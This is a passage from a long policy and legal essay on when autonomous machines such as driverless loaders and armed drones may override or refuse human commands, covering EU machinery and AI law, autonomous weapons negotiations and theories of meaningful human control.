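NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes in a discussion of ground collision systems for airliners that pilots insist on having final authority. They have a better claim to it than most operators in this comparison, because a pilot who wrongly cancels a pull-up will usually die in the crash and so has every reason to be careful. A wheel loader driver who wrongly cancels a stop survives, and a remote operator may be in another city. Pilots also train for such decisions in simulators.

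The harm from false triggers differs just as much. A loader that stops when nobody is near usually delays its driver by a few minutes, while an airliner that dives for no reason can kill everyone on board. A cancel function therefore prevents far more harm in an aircraft, provided the crew can use it in time.

In fighters, Auto GCAS is designed to put not interfering with the pilot above preventing a collision. Pilots can reasonably accept this because the extra risk is mostly their own. The same priorities would be wrong for a machine among pedestrians. A mine that put its truck's schedule above a mechanic's safety, for example, would be accepting the risk on the mechanic's behalf.

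## European law: protecting bystanders and keeping a human supervisor

Two European laws deal with who may command a driverless loader or mining truck. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to protect people even if a remote supervisor orders it to do something else. The AI Act requires the makers of some AI systems to let a person override those systems. If a loader uses AI to recognize people and stops when its supervisor thinks nobody is there, the first law seems to require it to stay stopped, while the second seems to require that the supervisor be able to restart it.

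The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory robots, excavators and mining trucks, but not cars, aircraft, weapons or machines built specially for the military or police. Manufacturers must meet the safety requirements in Annex III before they sell a machine.

### Protection that works without the operator

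Manufacturers must first remove hazards where they can, then protect people against the others, and only then warn users about any remaining risk. They therefore can't rely on an operator's attention where a protective device would work.

Annex III also limits what operators can do to that device. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in a risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. Protective devices must remain fully effective or stop the machine, and must not be easy to bypass. Foreseeable human errors must not lead to danger. A remote operator could surely be expected to mistake a kneeling worker for a shadow on a screen at some point, so a manufacturer that let the operator dismiss detections would have to show that this mistake could not hurt anyone.

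Extra rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means that their software changes its behaviour as it learns. Such a machine must stay within the task and space that the manufacturer has defined, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. If its safety functions depend on software, it must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the company must keep the data for a year. Under the regulation, the only purpose of these records is to show national authorities that the machine complies. They could also be used to count how often a loader stops when nobody is near, but the regulation does not require this.

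An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Unless the risk assessment calls for both, a loader behind a fence with interlocked gates may lawfully have no sensor for people. Someone who climbed over the fence, as the repairman at the Kawasaki plant did, would have no protection.

There is one exception for work that people can only do with a protective device switched off. The operator selects a special mode, which must meet four conditions:

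- It disables all other modes.
- Dangerous movements continue only while the operator holds down a control.
- They happen only under reduced risk, for example at low speed.
- Nobody can start them by triggering the machine's sensors.

If a machine cannot meet all four, the manufacturer must make the work area safe in another way. The operator must also be able to control the parts from where he or she is working on them. A robot's manual mode follows the same pattern.

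### What a supervisor may order from a distance

The European Union's old Machinery Directive assumed that a moving machine had a driver, who rode on it, walked beside it or steered it by remote control. The new Machinery Regulation adds the role of supervisor, who oversees an autonomous machine from a distance without watching it all the time. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and send an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen happens. It must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

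The supervisor may only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are operational. The supervisor therefore cannot use the special mode from a distance, because a protective device is off in that mode.

One clause bars the supervisor from overruling a protective function. It requires the control system to perform its safety functions by itself "even when actions are ordered by using a remote supervisory function". The supervisor can order a stopped machine to restart, but the order does not cancel the reason for the stop. Industry seems to read the role in much the same way. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European association of farm machinery manufacturers, describes a supervisor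 who receives alerts and can stop and restart the robot.

Autonomous Solutions' patent application describes an override button for instructing a stopped vehicle to continue. If the button cancelled a safety function, it would be hard to reconcile with this clause. A European patent would not change that, because a patent does not give permission to sell the machine.

Read literally, the wording about stopping allows a remote stop only while the supervisor can see the area, so a supervisor whose screen went black would lose the power to stop the loader when it was needed most. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the loader stop by itself when the picture fails, which also fits the rule that a lost connection must not lead to danger.

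Under Annex III, manufacturers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is consistent with the Finnish research on supervisors. But answering alerts can leave a supervisor little time to study each picture. If one person looks after ten loaders and each stops four times an hour, an alert arrives every 90 seconds on average.

### The overseer's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its strictest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

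The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. There must be a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. The overseer needs each of these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

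Article 14 applies to very different systems. A recruiter who overrides software that ranks job applicants invites someone the software had rejected, and nobody is physically hurt if the recruiter is wrong. An operator who overrides a loader's person detector could drive over the person.

### When AI in a machine is high-risk

An AI system in a machine is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the law requires a third party to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety functions that rely on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. A loader that compares a scanner's distance reading with a fixed limit uses no AI, so neither rule applies to it. A loader that relies on a neural network to recognize people is much more likely to be covered.

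It is less clear how the law applies if the manufacturer trained the network once and then froze it. "Self-evolving" suggests software that keeps learning on site, but a frozen network can also miss a person for reasons nobody foresaw, which is why lawmakers wanted a third party involved. Manufacturers have an incentive to read the term narrowly, so that it excludes frozen networks.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, defines a safety component more precisely. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count. For example, software that plans a loader's route to save fuel would normally be exempt, unless a fault could make the loader hit someone.

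### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they were still arguing about Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the product laws the act interacts with.

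That list has two parts. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices. Almost none of them apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent rules into the law on each product. The EU's Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlap between the two laws, so Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in a loader.

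Its content is due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, and provide a consistent level of protection. The Commission will add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

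| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on supervisors |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in Section A products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The Omnibus delayed the duties for AI in products by a year from their original date of August 2027. For up to 18 months from January 2027, a manufacturer could sell a loader that has to resist its supervisor's orders without meeting any requirement modelled on Article 14. There is no legal conflict during that time, but one could arise when the new requirements join the old ones in the same annex.

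### A loader stops for somebody the supervisor cannot see

Suppose that in 2029 a driverless loader is moving gravel in a quarry. Its neural network reports a person three metres ahead, and the loader brakes. The supervisor, in an office in another town, receives an alert and looks at the camera picture. She sees only gravel and presses "start". Under the Machinery Regulation, the result depends on why the loader stopped:

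| Reason for the stop | What happens after "start" |
|---|---|
| A worker is crouching where the camera does not show him | The loader stays where it is, because it still detects him |
| Dust looked like a person and has since settled | The loader drives on |
| Dirt on the lens looks like a person | The loader stays where it is until somebody cleans the lens |
| The detector has failed | The start order must not work, because a protective device is not operational |

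In the dust case, the loader might not have needed the supervisor, because the regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention if restarting creates no danger.

The supervisor cannot tell whether the loader has stopped because of a crouching worker or a dirty lens, because in both cases she sees empty gravel and a stopped loader. If she could override the stop, she would restart the loader in both cases and run over the worker. That is a good reason for the regulation not to let her override the stop, although it means that every time the lens is dirty, someone has to walk out to the loader and check whether anyone is there.

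The result under Article 14 is less certain. The network's output is that a person is ahead, and the supervisor disagrees. The article may require that she be able to act on her disagreement, depending on what "override or reverse" means for a machine that has already stopped.

### Does overriding include continuing?

On a stop-only reading, the supervisor must always be able to stop the loader but need not be able to make it continue, so the two laws agree. The words "override" and "reverse" still have a use, because a detector can miss a person as well as raise a false alarm. If the network classifies the way as clear but the supervisor sees a child on the screen, she reverses that output by stopping the loader. If she doesn't trust the network at all, she can take the loader out of service and have somebody drive it.

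The purpose of Article 14 supports this reading. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health and safety, and a power to drive towards a detected person would increase them. The article also requires oversight powers only as appropriate and proportionate, so a supervisor's powers can differ from a recruiter's.

On a full-override reading, the overseer must be able to reverse any output, including a detection. Article 14 mentions stopping separately, so overriding arguably means more than stopping. Safety also supports this reading. If a dirty lens makes a loader stop on a level crossing, a supervisor who sees a train coming cannot prevent a collision without the power to reverse the detection. But if this reading is right, no loader could comply with both requirements, because Annex III would require the manufacturer to let the supervisor reverse the detection and also to keep the loader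 still.

The stop-only reading is more convincing for remote supervisors because the clause on supervisory orders was written for their situation, while Article 14 was written for AI in general. The Omnibus also lets the Commission add requirements to Annex III but not remove existing ones, so the clause should survive.

A manufacturer might try to satisfy both readings by fitting a neural network that the supervisor could overrule and a simple laser scanner that she could not, so that the scanner would keep protecting people. This works only if the scanner is good enough alone. If the loader also needs the network to protect people, overruling it removes a safety function, which the regulation forbids. If the scanner is enough, the manufacturer could leave the network out of the safety case, as Ding and colleagues did with their humanoid's own obstacle stop. The network might then not be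 a safety component, and whether the supervisor could overrule it would matter much less.

The level crossing and the trapped worker remain the best arguments for letting someone order a machine to move even though it detects a person. The Machinery Regulation does not rule this out altogether, because its clause on supervisors concerns remote orders. A manufacturer could provide a special mode at the machine, explained in its rescue instructions, in which somebody standing next to a trapped worker holds down a button to back the loader away slowly. This would often be too slow for a loader stopped on a level crossing. The supervisor could still remotely order the loader to move to a safe position, but that would help only if the loader no longer detected a person. A designer who expects loaders to cross railway lines should therefore have them check that the far side is clear before they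 start across.

### Scholars, standards and guidance

Some legal scholars would give machines more authority than the regulation does. In *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots*, Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023) propose that robots working alongside people should enforce workplace safety rules, both in their own movements and on the people they work with. They argue that this may be safer and cheaper than leaving enforcement to people. In their view, the Machinery Regulation closes some gaps but is far from sufficient, and they want a new EU regulation that covers workplace safety and AI together.

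They wrote before the AI Act was final, and part of their argument depends on future quantum computing, so it is little help in interpreting the law on loaders today. But they also observe that designers often assume a human intervention is a correction, and that a robot needs some way to distinguish corrections from noise. When the supervisor presses "start", the loader cannot detect whether she has looked carefully or is clearing her thirtieth alert of the hour. Ignoring the order while the sensor still detects somebody is a crude solution, but an inspector can test it.

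Harmonised standards could eventually supply a better one. These are European technical standards whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal, and the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows them meets the requirements they cover. An ISO standard, such as the one for factory robots, has this effect only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. The EU's Omnibus gives the late arrival of AI standards as a reason for delaying the AI Act's duties, and it requires the Commission to request standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product laws together. Until AI standards for machinery exist, those written for the AI Act will serve for machines too.

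The Commission has also been slow with guidance. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. By August 2027 it must also publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws, but the Omnibus limits these to Section A, which no longer includes machinery.

A company designing a loader in December 2026 can therefore rely on the rules about supervisors, which are final, but has to guess how the Commission will put Article 14 into the delegated acts. The safest choice is a loader that a supervisor can always stop and that, while it detects a person, can be moved only by somebody standing beside it. The Commission could remove the uncertainty by writing those requirements into the acts.

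## Autonomous weapons: calling off an attack when civilians are near

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, and its AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, so neither law protects a bystander from an armed drone. International humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern armed conflict, applies instead. It lets an attacker endanger civilians to some extent, so a person beside the target does not automatically halt an attack the way a person in front of a loader halts the loader.

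The problem is hardest with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. If civilians turn up before it strikes, there may be nobody able to call off the attack.

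### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists the precautions an attacker must take. Whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low. Even after launch, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

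The last ground requires a judgement. An attack on a truck full of missiles might still be lawful if a farmer is walking past, but an attack on an empty truck beside a full school bus almost certainly would not be. The article gives no number of civilians and no distance in metres, so an engineer cannot use it to set a trigger as they could with a factory standard.

In practice, the duty also depends on whether the attacker can see civilians in time to change the attack. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. According to NATO, a passenger train appeared on the crew's screen less than a second before the first bomb hit, too late to steer the bomb away. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia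 war crimes tribunal recommended against investigating the attack, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb.

The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. The Red Cross considers them still bound by the duty to cancel an attack, because it regards that duty as customary law. The four states do not accept every part of the protocol as custom.

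### A drone that loses its link

In one hypothetical case, an operator sends a loitering munition, an armed drone that can circle before it dives, against an ammunition truck on an empty road. Ten minutes later, jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone. A minibus then stops beside the truck, and its passengers get out.

On a narrow reading of Article 57, nobody has to cancel the attack, because the duty falls on people and the minibus has not become apparent to any person, though the drone's camera may have recorded it. On a broader reading, the commander's decisions at launch also count. The commander knew then that jamming was possible and that civilians use the road, so the feasible precautions included choosing a weapon that could deal with both. This reading is more convincing, since otherwise a force could escape the duty by choosing weapons that send nothing back to their operators.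 It still has to allow for artillery shells, which nobody can recall either, but a shell is in the air for only a minute or so, while the drone may circle for an hour or more.

Once the link has gone, the drone can do one of four things:

| Action | What the drone has to determine | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the truck as planned | Nothing new | It kills the passengers |
| Abort | Whether people may have entered the danger area | It loses the target, and the warhead has to come down somewhere |
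| Wait | The same, again and again | The passengers may still be there when the battery runs low |
| Attack a different truck | Whether that truck is military, who is near it and whether the harm would be excessive | It carries out an attack that nobody has assessed |

A drone that aborts an attack only has to determine whether civilians are near, and it can abort whenever that is in doubt. If it is wrong, an ammunition truck survives. A drone that picks another truck has to make every assessment Article 57 requires by itself, and if it is wrong, it kills people in a place where its operator never intended an attack. The operator decided to destroy one truck under conditions that no longer hold, so aborting stays within that decision, while attacking another truck is a new one. The design for a remotely driven wheelchair sets the same limit, allowing its sensors to halt the chair but never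 to start or steer it.

A drone can reasonably wait for a while, and Article 57 mentions suspending an attack. The minibus may drive off or the link may return. But the drone needs a deadline, after which it should abort while it still has enough power to reach a safe place.

A loader is safe when it stands still, but a drone with a live warhead must fly to empty ground and disarm or destroy itself there. If it falls, it may hit somebody or leave an unexploded charge where it lands. Crews who guide missiles by laser sometimes steer them into open ground when a civilian appears, but this works only if there is open ground within reach.

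The drone also reaches a point after which it can no longer abort. If it dives at 40 m/s and needs 100 metres to pull away, it must abort at least 2.5 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 37.5 metres in that time. If the warhead endangers people within 50 metres, the drone has to monitor a radius of almost 90 metres around the truck. This calculation resembles the one for the protective separation distance around a robot, except that nobody controls who drives into the area around the truck.

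While the operator's link to the weapon works, there is a legal case for letting the operator cancel an automatic abort. An attack near civilians can be lawful, and the operator may know that the people beside the target are soldiers. Once jamming cuts the link, no person can weigh new facts, so an abort that nobody can cancel takes no further control away from the operator.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

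In an April 2013 paper on UK policy, Article 36, a British organization named after the protocol's article on legal reviews of new weapons, called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In a memo for diplomats that November, it listed three elements of that control: the operator must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome. All three concerned the decision to attack. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added the potential for timely intervention, which the drone's operator has lost.

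The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what "meaningful" meant. Philosophers later tried to define it through the conditions of tracking and tracing, which the next section covers. In 2014 states began to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing treaty negotiations at that year's Review Conference.

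Pressure grew outside the CCW. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In a later resolution, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations".

That work had taken the form of a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair of the CCW's expert group, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In its briefing *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025), Article 36 welcomed the process as a basis for negotiating a treaty, although the draft did not use the organization's own term, "meaningful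 human control".

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records a debate over human control of autonomous weapons. The United States maintained that humanitarian law does not itself require human control. The United Kingdom agreed, but replied that people cannot comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. Brazil favoured the term "context-appropriate" because the control a weapon needs depends on the system, its surroundings and its mission.

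Brazil has a point, because a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship on the open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But a government can call almost any arrangement appropriate to its context, and the text included no test for showing that such a claim was wrong. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair also moved the phrase in December 2025 from the part on existing law to the part on specific rules for these weapons. The new version no longer contained the prohibition and stated only that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law.

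### What the December 2025 text asks of a weapon

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) prohibits using a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It then lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control, three of which are directly relevant to the drone.

States should limit which types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, how many attacks it can carry out, and where and for how long it can operate. A separate clause would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Some weapons already work within such limits. For example, crews can program the British Brimstone missile to search for vehicles only inside a chosen area and to destroy itself if it finds none.

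The time limit may protect more civilians than any sensor. If civilians pass the truck at random, once an hour on average, the chance that one passes within 30 seconds is less than 1%, but within two hours it is 86%. A commander who allows the drone ten minutes instead of two hours reduces the chance to about 15%, even if the camera fails.

The text would also have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Aborting an attack changes neither the target nor the area, so the clause does not restrict it. If the operator's parameters specify one truck, attacking a different truck requires a new human decision, but if they cover all military trucks in the valley, the drone can move on to the next one without changing them. An operator can therefore satisfy the clause by giving very broad orders,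 which makes the limits on targets and area more important.

Finally, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Only the second option helps after the link fails. The clause does not specify what should trigger the self-deactivation or self-destruction, so a timer would be enough. A drone that disarms itself after two hours would comply even if it killed the minibus passengers in the eleventh minute.

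The CCW has set stricter technical requirements before. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. A similar figure for drones that lose contact would give inspectors a measurable standard.

### What left the September 2026 session

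The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the operational limits, the requirement that only humans change mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate a weapon. It also asked them to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

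Several provisions were dropped. One paragraph in the December text would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair removed it on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

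It is less clear what happened to the clause on mission parameters. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorized. The following week, at the preparatory meeting covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements. Delegates may have cut the clause on the last evening, or France may have thought the remaining words too weak to count. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

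The word order also changed. The United States and the chair both described the agreed concept as "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether the control has to be human. Italy said people could exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control. On that reading, the drone's operator exercised enough control by launching it with suitable settings.

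The definition of an autonomous weapon became clearer and now depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by personnel, such as one military formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A system that chooses targets from a class counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The distinction is similar to the difference between a drone that may attack one particular truck or abort and a drone that may attack any truck it finds.

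### When a person's presence triggers the attack

A person's proximity can also set off a weapon, as it does with an anti-personnel mine. An autonomous weapon could detect someone with a camera and fire a gun. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), presented in August, proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines. The prohibition would also cover weapons whose stored target profile represents people.

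The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The weapon would have to spare civilians and also soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, even though those soldiers wear the same uniform as the ones it may lawfully attack. The ICRC also warns that armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons, and that police forces might use them even though human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

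The paper proposes a second restriction, which would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects are military only because of how someone is using them at the time. A bus that carries troops in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon, and a weapon relying on the morning's information would then attack civilians. The December text included a limit of this kind, but it was removed from the July 2026 draft.

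There is a serious military objection to the ban on targeting people. Many soldiers fight on foot, and jamming can make remote control impossible, so an army that kept to the ban might have no drone able to attack advancing infantry. Support for the mine treaty has weakened for similar reasons, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave it. The ban does have a military disadvantage, but the ICRC's point about surrender still applies, because a weapon that targets people would have to recognize within seconds that a soldier has raised his hands.

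Verification would be difficult because a drone that aborts an attack when it detects people needs much the same camera and software as one that targets them. An inspector who examined only the hardware could not tell the two drones apart.

### The case for existing law, and the US directive

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States also opposes a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Türkiye does not want the agreed elements to become the basis for such an instrument.

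This position has merit because the existing rules prohibit indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, including those not yet invented, while a detailed treaty can be out of date within a few years. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and a drone that aborts an attack because a minibus is near would be an example. India, which welcomed the agreed elements, warned against stigmatizing the technology.

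But the existing rules apply to people, and in the drone case no person knows what is happening. The rules do not specify how long a weapon may fly without contact or what it must do when contact ends. Armies could specify both in their own regulations, and the US military has done so in part.

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, but senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A weapon that cannot complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned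 platform that lost communications could attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected.

These requirements address the drone's central problem more concretely than the December rolling text does. A drone that exceeds its time limit after losing its link cannot obtain further input, so it has to end the attack. But the directive does not mention civilians as a trigger, and a minibus can arrive well within the time limit. The directive is also an internal policy, which the department can change or waive without other countries' consent. Its word "appropriate" leaves commanders about as much discretion as "context-appropriate" does. iTnews' *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* reports that Human Rights Watch challenged the United States in 2023 to define the term.

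### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

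The parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group is to recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and the options could include a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

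Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee the month before to negotiate an instrument. Fewer states, about 100, support binding rules, presumably because some want an instrument but don't want to be bound by it.

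The mandate goes further than the 2021 mandate, which gave the experts ten days to consider possible measures. Any of the 128 parties can still block the result in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could include the ICRC's ban in full, but the largest producers of autonomous weapons would probably not join.

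### Can a sensor recognize a civilian?

Weapons could abort attacks automatically without a treaty if their detectors were good enough to trust. Detecting a person is easier than identifying a civilian, because civilian status is a legal category that often has no visible sign. A person beside an ammunition truck may be its driver, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. A drone that aborted whenever it detected a person would protect all three, but it would rarely attack anything, because military trucks usually have soldiers in or near them.

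Cars' record of detecting people is not encouraging. Two production models failed to brake for a dummy in reflective clothing in most night-time tests, and Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian although it had tracked her for more than five seconds. Those systems had to detect people on a road a short distance ahead, whereas a drone has to detect them from hundreds of metres above, perhaps through smoke, when they may be hiding from it.

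Human observers make grave mistakes too. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, believing it belonged to an attacker. An Air Force inquiry found that the video showed a child two minutes before the launch. Software designed only to detect children might have detected this one, so even an imperfect detector could serve as a useful second check.

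How useful depends on how commanders respond to it. Suppose that civilians arrive in 50 of 1,000 attacks after the link has failed. A detector that recognizes them 90% of the time, and wrongly reports civilians in 20% of the other attacks, would produce these results:

| | Attacks | Aborted | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians arrive | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| No civilians arrive | 950 | 190 | 760 |

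The detector reduces the number of attacks with civilians present from 50 to 5, but it also triggers falsely 190 times. An army might accept that. But if commanders trusted the detector enough to send drones to places where civilians arrive half the time, it would miss them in 50 attacks out of 1,000, and civilians would be no safer than before. A force that installs an automatic abort therefore has to keep the launch rules it would apply without one.

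An enemy would also learn what makes the drone turn away. The cheapest decoys are a few heated mannequins, or pictures of people on the roof of the truck. If the drone aborts whenever it loses its link, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. Designers can require two kinds of sensor to agree before the drone aborts, or let it continue briefly without a link, but each measure makes it more likely that the drone will attack real civilians.

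A crueller method is to keep real people near the truck. Additional Protocol I prohibits using civilians as shields, but the attacker still has a duty to protect them, so the drone should still abort. A reliable abort would make hostages more valuable to an enemy willing to break the law. If mannequins worked equally well, that enemy would have less reason to use hostages, which is one reason not to make the detector too hard to fool.

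These tricks make the attacker miss a target and lose a drone. If the drone chooses a new target by itself, the same enemy could cause much more harm, for example by making a civilian bus look like a missile launcher.

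## Theories of human control and of justified refusal

Philosophers of moral responsibility have tried to define "meaningful human control" for civilian machines as well as weapons. Robotics researchers have been working out when a machine should refuse a command and who may overrule the refusal. Both lines of work apply when a loader has braked for a worker but its operator wants to drive on.

### Tracking

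Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for what they do. On this theory, a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for blame, if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street, recognize a strong reason to help and still be unable to leave the house. The phobia does not respond to that reason, so the person lacks the control that would justify blame.

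Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. Their first condition, tracking, requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which tests a belief by asking what the believer would have thought if the facts had been different. A person detector would have to pass two such tests:

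- If somebody were in the zone, the detector would report a person.
- If nobody were in the zone, it would not.

A detector needs more than a good record to pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A detector trained mainly on workers in orange vests could similarly miss a person in a grey coat, and nobody would notice the fault until such a person came near. No detector passes in every imaginable situation, so the required reliability depends on what the machine is for.

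### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to machines that many people design and use. Their second condition requires at least one of these people to understand what the machine can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

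Responsibility can disappear even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it, so it is not under meaningful human control. The same could happen on a building site if the engineer knew that the loader's sensor misses people crouching behind a heap of sand, but the site manager, who is responsible for pedestrians, believed it detects everyone.

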